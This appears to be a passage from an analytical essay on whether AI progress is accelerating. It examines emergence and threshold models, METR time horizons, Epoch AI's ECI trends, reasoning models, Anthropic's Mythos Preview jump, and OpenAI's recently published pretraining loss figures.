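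Real language fits the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, predictions of most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, and only some improved in a single step. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many pieces at once, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that a small Pythia model seemed to predict by the same means, such as tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The method's uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is not a strict test of it.

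*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but finds that the earlier model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Its proposed "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another, matches published scaling laws better on this point but does not fully describe them.

Under the theory, the same progress can appear to speed up or slow down, depending on how it is measured. The exponent for the Pythia models was about 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of learned pieces removes 5.6% of the loss that can still be removed, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many pieces. If developers double the size of their models every year, the number of pieces learned each year also doubles, so a count of new abilities accelerates. The removable loss falls by 5.6% each year, which is a steady decline on a logarithmic axis,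 but the absolute improvement shrinks each year. If x is the logarithm of model size, x″ is zero throughout, and the count rises entirely because of the crowding of new abilities at larger x.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains how time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, can grow exponentially without any change in the speed of the underlying process. When every token of an answer has to be right, halving the removable loss per token doubles the length of answer that a model completes half the time. The paper estimates that each halving takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the length of manageable tasks therefore grows exponentially too, while loss shows diminishing returns.

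### Acceleration without jumps

Progress can also accelerate without any sudden abilities. Suppose every task's score climbs evenly from 0 to 100% over 60 points of capability, and capability rises by 12 points in one year, 18 in the next and 27 in the third. A task that starts at zero reaches 20% after the first year, 50% after the second and 95% after the third. The speed of progress goes up by half each year, but the score never rises by more than four percentage points in a month, so nobody would report a sudden ability.

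Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Epoch AI dates a faster trend on ECI to early 2024, when many people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. If the break is real and not a product of changing benchmarks, progress began to accelerate while the general mood in the field was disappointment.

The best evidence that fast progress can be gradual comes from a study of ordinary office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of each job gave over 60,000 ratings, and a response counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The researchers wanted to know whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", in which models go from nearly always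 failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks, or as a "rising tide", in which success rates rise across all tasks.

The study found broad, gradual improvement. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%, and in roughly half of the job families, length made no statistically significant difference. Newer frontier models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

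The same data can make progress look slow or fast. The failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve, but the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Both figures are right. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, so a gain of 8 to 10 points a year is equivalent to four or five doublings. Task length can therefore double very quickly without any single worker finding the change abrupt.

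The choice of tasks may make progress look smoother than it is. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%, so their sample leaves out work that models could not yet help with, where models would still have thresholds to cross. Their data also cover too short a period to show whether progress is accelerating.

### Surprise and speed

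Uncertainty about the capability level at which an ability will appear is a reason to prepare for early arrival, but it gives no reason to think that abilities will arrive sooner on average, though people often infer faster progress from surprise. Suppose forecasters place an ability's threshold between 30 and 50 points, and capability rises from zero by 1 point a month. The ability will then arrive between month 30 and month 50. If forecasters learn that the threshold is less certain and could be anywhere from 20 to 60 points, the range widens to months 20 to 60, but its midpoint stays at month 40. If progress were instead twice as fast, the original range would become months 15 to 25, which is both earlier and narrower.

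Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the emergence of abilities in neural networks is genuine. Each artificial neuron follows simple rules, but the network's behaviour is so sensitive to its parts that predicting when an ability will appear is practically impossible. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by one part in ten billion had as much effect as replacing all the starting weights at random. Even if he is right, his argument concerns the thresholds at which abilities appear, and doesn't establish how fast AI is progressing or whether that progress is accelerating.

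Forecasts of METR's time horizons have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. The arguments had seemed reasonably compelling, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps.

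The opposite surprise followed within months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of that year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks prevents a strict comparison, but the January median no longer looks far off. The apparent break in the trend in March was at least partly due to progress arriving early and a noisy measurement.

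### When a new ability does raise the speed

The threshold model assumes that the abilities AI models gain don't affect how fast x rises. We can infer acceleration from emergence when this assumption fails and passing a threshold changes x′, the rate at which x rises, or brings other thresholds closer.

A new ability most clearly speeds up progress when it helps build the next model, for example by writing training code or choosing experiments. If this happens only once, progress continues at a higher but constant rate. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and how strongly AI research feeds back on itself in this way is an empirical question.

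Gaining one ability can also unlock others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of the METR paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports that a version of GPT-3 answered 65% of METR's shortest, single-step questions but scored zero on the main collection of software tasks, partly because it couldn't write commands in the required format even after a reminder. An agent without that skill can do almost nothing in a software environment, so hundreds of other possible abilities depend on it. Later models use such tools without trouble, and a skill that models already have can't produce a second burst of new abilities.

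Whether new abilities lead to lasting acceleration by unlocking others depends on how many each one unlocks. Suppose each new ability brings m others within reach on average. If m is one half, a breakthrough leads to one half of a further ability, then one quarter, then one eighth, and so on, for a total of one. If m is above one, each round is larger than the last. We can't infer m from how dramatic the first ability is, because m depends on what researchers and models can do with that ability afterwards.

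It is also hard to tell from a score whether a new ability is general. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) warns that a jump on a task doesn't show whether the network acquired one reusable computation or several partial skills together. A reusable computation might help with thousands of other tasks, while the partial skills might help with none.

### Planning, error correction and time horizons

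A third possibility is that AI systems learn a skill general enough to apply to harder cases without further breakthroughs. Planning and error correction are the usual candidates. Todd reports a common view that an agent that has learned to plan and correct errors well enough for multiweek tasks should also manage multimonth ones. Time horizons would then grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

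A simple model of failure shows what this argument has to add. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a roughly constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. An agent with a horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

P = 2^(−t/h)

If developers halve the risk every seven months, horizons at every success rate double every seven months, which is exponential growth and nothing more.

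Error correction could change this. If an agent catches a share s of its mistakes before they ruin the task, its horizon is proportional to 1/(1 − s). As s rises from 0 to 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the horizon grows by successive factors of 1.25, 1.33, 1.5 and 2, so equal gains in this one skill make the horizon grow faster and faster. At 100% the horizon would be infinite. There is some evidence that this skill has improved. When METR staff examined failed runs, they found that more than a third of those by a GPT-4 model came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 out of 32 for o1, an early reasoning model.

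In another version of the argument, going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks may take more new skills than going from one-week to ten-week tasks. If the first tenfold increase in task length takes eight new skills, the next takes four and the one after that takes two, an AI that gains one skill a month will make these increases in eight months, then four, then two. The length of the tasks it can complete grows at an accelerating rate, even though it gains skills at a constant rate, because each increase takes fewer new skills.

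Both versions depend on what happens as errors become rare. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two reasons for failing at long tasks. One is that the task is hard, in which case a more capable model may see the solution. The other is that the task has many steps, since any nonzero rate of random errors the agent can't recover from will eventually ruin a long enough task. No known method brings an error rate to exactly zero. In the formula above, s can approach 100% without reaching it, and if developers only halve the share of uncaught mistakes at regular intervals, growth is exponential again.

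The METR paper argues that a general AI able to do everything human experts can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite horizon by definition, so the trend must eventually grow faster than any exponential. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, another LessWrong post, replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. The same premise could equally show that the present course doesn't lead to such an AI. METR's measure also gives people a finite horizon. Professionals whom METR paid to spend up to eight hours on a task had a horizon of about an hour and a half, which METR considers artificially low because some gave up early or lacked the right expertise.

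A commenter on Todd's post raises a more practical objection. A junior software developer who gets good at multiweek tasks, such as building a major feature with little supervision, doesn't automatically become as good as a senior developer at guiding a million-line project over several years. If the general-skill argument were right, the commenter writes, the first skill should bring the second.

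The objection shows that long projects need more than the same skills applied for longer. They also need judgement about what to build and a memory of why earlier decisions were made. The objection is weaker against the claim about growth, because many junior developers become senior ones, and the dispute is over how long the equivalent step would take an AI. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* notes that a good week on a work trial predicts years of good work for people, but AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. Success on a short task is therefore weaker evidence of success on a long one for an AI than for a person.

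METR's test of real work partly supports this. Because contractors didn't know the code, they took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a software project as its regular maintainers did. One fix, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes, and the three models tested in early 2025 failed at it in about 30 attempts. Those models are old, but a lack of context is a different obstacle from poor planning.

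Later analysts fitted curves to METR's data and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. This would support the general-skill argument, since an agent that got through the first hours would probably get through the rest. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves can't support that conclusion. If some tasks carry a high constant risk and others a low one, agents soon fail at the risky tasks. The remaining runs are then mostly on safer tasks, so the average risk falls even though no task became safer. Zhao then tested two reasoning models on a chain of steps and on a version twice as long. In all four experiments, average accuracy on the same opening steps was lower in the longer version. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A long task may therefore be harder than a series of short ones,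 even at its beginning. However, the test task was artificial, and frontier agents may handle length better.

Progress also differs between kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. A skill that works across long programming tasks may fail on tasks whose results nobody can quickly check. Still, *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* finds superexponential growth quite plausible, especially in AI research. Few projects inside AI companies seem to last longer than a year, so agents could take over much of that work without ever managing a multiyear project.

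Forecasts depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or superexponential. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take T/(1 − d) months when d is below 1. With T at 4 and d at 0.92, that is 50 months, but with d at 1 the total time is infinite. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a widely used forecasting tool, includes such a parameter. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, raising d from 0.92 to 1 with the other settings at their defaults moves the model's forecast for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from July 2034 to after 2045.

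The measurements aren't yet precise enough to determine d. With T at 4, three doublings take 11.1 months if d is 0.92 and 12 months if it is 1, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty about any one model. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues also estimated 3.6 months in November. The two estimates give no sign that the doubling time shrank during 2026, but they use many of the same models, so they would be slow to reveal a change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times change doubling times by less than 10%, though they change the horizons themselves much more.

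## Telling a one-off jump from a faster trend

A single model that lands far above the trend doesn't show that the trend has changed. One way to find out is to extend the old trend line and measure how far above it later models lie. After a one-off jump, this gap stays the same size. If progress has become faster, the gap widens steadily, and if progress is still accelerating, it widens by more each year. For a jump of J points at time t₀, followed by an extra speed of c points a year,

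gap at time t = J + c·(t − t₀)

At the moment of the break the second term is zero, so the first model after it provides no evidence about c. How long it takes to estimate c depends on how much models scatter around their trend. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the models that set ECI records from late 2024 onwards were typically about a point above or below the fitted line. If the trend becomes 8 points a year faster, the gap between the old and new trends widens by 2 points in the first three months, which scatter could easily hide, and by 8 points after a year.

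### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of trend in four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two that the researchers built themselves. They built one from several mathematics tests and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs.

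They compared eight curves on each metric. The simplest was a single straight line, which means constant speed. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a jump and a new slope. A third was a line that could bend once, at whatever point best fitted the data. The other five curved upwards to different degrees, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

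A curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the models available at a certain date, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also tried several ways of selecting the data. In one, they filled in a value for every day between releases, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

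On ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index together, separate lines for reasoning models and other models forecast best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On any one metric, though, several of the upward curves also did well, so it remains unclear whether there was a sharp break in 2024 or a smoother acceleration. The researchers also already knew that reasoning models had done well when they separated them from the others, and forecasting tests can't remove that hindsight.

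WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break. Still, the result is consistent with Epoch AI's warning about the three metrics that did speed up. Those metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of problems. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

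In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted the two lines again, using only ECI. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If the older line is extended at 6 points a year, the gap between the lines in September 2024 is the jump, and the growth of that gap afterwards is due to the faster trend.

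| Date | Line for reasoning models | Older line, extended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 |
| June 2025 | 147.8 | 137.3 | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 162.0 | 143.7 | 18.3 |

The initial jump equaled about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 it made up only a quarter of the gap between actual progress and the old trend, and the faster trend had produced the rest. On this evidence, reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend.

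The older line is the weak point because it isn't very straight. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record had reached only 126.5 when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. Over the next twelve months, the best non-reasoning models gained 11 points, which is closer to the rate for reasoning models than to the fitted line's 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which included models up to December 2025, also dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It found that ECI grew 90% faster after that date and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

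It is fairly certain that progress on these metrics sped up during 2024, but less certain that reasoning models caused it. GPT-4 may have been an unusually large step followed by a lull, which would make the next year's recovery look like acceleration. Developers may also have been improving models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, before any model reasoned at length. Epoch AI treats "reasoning" as a rough label for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

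### Time horizons up to November 2026

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. Greenblatt calculated doubling times in August 2025, and the most recent figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues at METR.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
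| Estimate of 20 November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

On a logarithmic axis, the latest trend rises nearly twice as fast as the long-run one, close to the ratio on ECI. The rows come from different collections of tasks and overlap in time, so they don't prove that the doubling time has shrunk steadily. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

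Part of the earlier rise in time horizons may come from the scale used to measure them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely increased with length between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. It can't explain the speed since then, because the best horizon was already about an hour by March 2025.

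An error that grows with task length distorts a trend more than one that affects every model equally. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the newest models' horizons more than older models'. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That is roughly five weeks of progress at the current pace, which is too little to remove the acceleration but enough to mislead someone comparing two neighbouring models. ErnestScribbler points to a possible error in the other direction that METR's public data can't rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled professionals, their times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical worker, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

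By the spring, the best models were solving so many of the tasks in METR's old set that the set could hardly distinguish between them. The harder set METR used in November includes some open-ended tasks. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. According to Newsroom America, however, they did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The day after the update, the technology writer Naam (2026) challenged this whole account in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about the work their staff give to AI. Extrapolating from ECI to METR's scale suggested that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

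A large gap like this is compatible with a faster trend, since two horizons that differ by a constant factor double at the same rate. Some of the gap may also come from impossible requests in a company's files. If a tenth or a fifth of the requests are impossible for anyone, an 80% horizon will stay short however good the models become. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, the acceleration is mainly limited to tidy, checkable tasks.

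### A gain that comes only once

One view is that the faster trend is itself a one-off gain. Reinforcement learning started as a very small part of training, so developers could multiply it many times at little cost. Once it uses as much computing power as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the total computing budget.

Suppose a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. Each year it triples its total training compute and multiplies the amount used for reinforcement learning by 20. Reinforcement learning's share rises to about 7% after one year and 44% after two. A third twentyfold increase would need almost three times that year's total compute. The developer has had two years of unusually fast progress, and could not have told from the trend line alone that it was about to end.

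During those two years, the gap from the old trend line widens just as it would under a permanently faster trend. The test from the beginning of this section is therefore reliable only after the cause has had its full effect. Telling the two apart earlier requires looking at what is driving the gain.

Even a temporary gain of this kind would be large. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months for two years, instead of every seven months, they would end up more than nine times as long as they would otherwise have been. That extra growth would take nearly two years at the old speed.

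People who held this view in early 2026 expected the slowdown that year or in 2027, but it had not arrived by November. ECI records stayed close to the 14-point line through June and rose above it in the autumn, and METR's doubling time had not lengthened. The forecast could still come true in 2027, or reinforcement learning may already have slowed while something else, such as AI help with research, took its place. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) suspects that reinforcement learning now takes such a large share of training compute that developers may be unable to double it again.

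### Claude Mythos Preview

The second case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic tracks its models on AECI, its own version of ECI, which adds internal benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At the earlier rate, that 8-point gain would have taken six months.

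The title's larger figure comes from a trend Anthropic fitted. If the new line starts at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the speed rises by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, the speed rises by a factor of 4.28, from 15.7 to 67.4, and two months at that rate equal 8.6 months at the earlier one. But the line starting at Opus 4.6 covers only two months, so its slope is essentially the size of the jump divided by the time between two announcements. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about a third lower.

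Forecasting AI Futures also calculated that if the pace lasted, which it called unlikely, time horizons would double every month and pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was 27 hours, and no change of tasks could account for a difference that large.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump, and each implies something different about the models that came next.

- Chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Later models should return to the trend of the field as a whole.
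- An unusually large training run. Models of that size should keep their lead, but growth should go back to its old speed.
- General skill as an agent, including planning and error correction. Later models should keep pulling further ahead on long tasks.
- Faster research, because AI had made Anthropic's staff much more productive. The gap should widen on most kinds of task.

Todd favoured two explanations, chance or catching up and a large training run, but didn't rule out the others. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests a network about five times as large. But Greenblatt's rough guess for its training compute, 10²⁷ operations, is about what the industry's long-run trend would predict, though the run may still have been large for Anthropic. Todd thought AI helped researchers too little for faster research to explain the jump.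 Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible and could confidently credit the advances it had identified to human research, but it kept the details secret.

### What later models showed

Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases also scored above the ECI trend. The table gives each model's distance from Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so that row uses an outside estimate.

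| Model | Date | ECI | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | about 161 | about +1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |
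| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | −2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | about +6 |

Much of the jump looks like catching up. Anthropic gained about 6 points on this scale between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It had started about 2 points below the trend line, which rose by a little over 2 points in those two months. Only the remaining 1.5 points put Anthropic ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached the same level sixteen days later.

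The estimate for Mythos Preview is shaky, however. Todd first treated it as an independent check on Anthropic's index, but a commenter pointed out that it was converted from Anthropic's own scores. Todd also reports that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. Correcting this would bring Mythos Preview even closer to the line.

The next releases didn't continue the rise. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored almost 4 points below the line, and Opus 4.7 also fell back to the old trend on Anthropic's index. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, too soon to have gained much from it. Fable 5, released in June, was above the line by less than the usual scatter, and by 1 September no model had beaten its score. An observer at the end of the summer had good reason to call Mythos Preview a one-off jump for Anthropic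 within a steady trend for the field.

In its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line, extended to that week, gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore at the top of that interval and about five months ahead of the trend. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) put both models at the top of ECI, and Epoch AI found them roughly level.

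A second company reached the same score, which makes an error in testing one model a less likely explanation and rules out the idea that Anthropic was only catching up. But the two models were released within days of each other, so their scores show the level reached at one time and can't be used to estimate a rate of progress. Epoch AI also recalculates every score as it adds new results. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about a point between two versions of the data, so the comparison with a trend line from September is approximate.

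Models released around May 2027 should be much more informative. The best of them should score about 175, on the old trend line, if the November scores were a chance high, about 181 if there was a one-off jump, and about 188 if the speed of progress has doubled. These differences are larger than the usual scatter. However, these predictions cover only benchmark scores. Hong's main test was whether six models, including these two, could do real work at Epoch AI to the standard expected of an employee, and none could.

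### Why unreleased models change the picture

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's chart of Anthropic's index included unreleased models. These matter because a developer's newest and strongest models are often unreleased, and the newest data points help most in telling a one-off jump from a faster trend.

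A hypothetical developer's models improve by 15 points a year. It then releases a larger model that scores 7 points above that trend, and six months later another that is also 7 points above it. Anyone who sees only these releases will conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old speed. But if the developer also has an unreleased model 14 points above the trend by the time of the second release, the gap has doubled in six months. Its best model has then improved at a rate of 29 points a year over those months, which looks like a faster trend.

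Releases can also mislead because companies sell models of several sizes. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came after Mythos Preview but were weaker, so a chart of every public model shows one high point followed by lower ones. dprkay redrew METR's chart with different selections of models to test how much this matters. When the fit allowed for a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the steeper line instead began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, the factor was 1.69. A jump alone didn't fit the data, but in both versions the slope increased by less than the doubling METR found.

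A fit to the smaller models, excluding Mythos, gave a gain of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. If both rates continued, the two lines would soon cross, so at least one rate can't last. dprkay suggests that the smaller models were partly catching up by learning from the outputs of the larger ones.

Adding unreleased models to a chart can also make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks earlier. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, and the same snapshot appears in the assessment as "Model 3 Early". If a chart dated public models by release but unreleased ones by testing, its newest points would sit about seven weeks too early. At 15 points a year, that adds about 2 points of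 false progress at the end of the line. Over a full year, this is too little to make 15 points a year look like 29, but over three months it would account for more than half of the apparent increase in speed.

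## Whether pretraining itself is speeding up

Researchers calculate both ECI and time horizons from task scores, so new tasks or stricter marking can change the trend. Pretraining loss has no pass mark and depends only on how much probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on this smooth quantity when they argued that scoring can create sudden jumps. If loss starts to fall faster, all-or-nothing scoring can't be the reason. Leading AI companies had rarely published pretraining loss figures, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December.

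### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models (models with no training beyond pretraining) in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He regards pretraining as training a compressor, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text. In his view, most other techniques harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced. OpenAI tested every model on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

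METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates rates from the chart by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break to 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. At the new rate, three years of the earlier progress take about five months.

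METR puts the factor at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. The steep line is also fitted to only about nine months of releases. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit, but its loss is lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, so loss had not stopped falling by November.

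Scaling laws, which Weng (2026) reviews in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, would lead one to expect the opposite. For effective compute C, a common form is

L = L∞ + A·C^(−a)

where L∞ is the loss that no scaling removes, and A and a are constants. If the logarithm of C grows by g each year, loss falls each year by about

a·g·(L − L∞)

The last factor shrinks as loss approaches its floor, so steady growth in effective compute reduces loss by less each year. To make the fall seven times as steep, g has to rise at least sevenfold. Because g is a logarithm, the compute growth this requires depends heavily on the earlier growth rate. A developer whose effective compute had been tripling every year would have to multiply it by about 2,200 a year (3⁷). One whose effective compute had been growing by 50% a year would have to multiply it by about 17 a year (1.5⁷), which is still very fast but much more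 plausible for a short period.

### Catching up or speeding up

OpenAI may well have started from such a low base. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the chart, Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He attributes OpenAI's progress during that plateau almost entirely to reasoning models and other training after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

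In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) builds an explanation on this lull, arguing that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its accumulated improvements and use computing power that earlier pretraining runs had left idle. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for a few overlapping increases in scale. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

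The position of GPT-4.5 supports gw. Mowshowitz reads its loss as similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released fourteen months later, so the first part of the steep fall only returned to a loss OpenAI had already reached with a very large model. On METR's fitted line, loss fell by about 0.09 nats between GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Spread over the 21 months since GPT-4.5, that is 0.05 nats a year, a little over twice the old rate instead of seven times. The figure is rough because individual models lie above or below the line, but it suggests that much of the sevenfold contrast comes from the lull before the break. A release of stored-up progress would be a one-off jump spread over several models, and it would look like a faster trend while it lasted.

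Measurement errors could also exaggerate the contrast. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer divides a piece of code into 250 tokens and a model's loss is 0.40 nats per token, or 100 nats in total. If the new tokenizer divides it into 240, an equally good model will have a loss of 0.417 nats per token. This false rise of 0.017 would hide most of a year's progress at the old rate. The change came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it may have made the earlier line too flat.

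Release dates are a smaller problem. If OpenAI began releasing models sooner after pretraining, progress would look faster than it was. But even if it had cut the delay by three months over the nine months after the break, twelve months of progress would have appeared in nine, making the apparent rate only about 1.3 times the true one.

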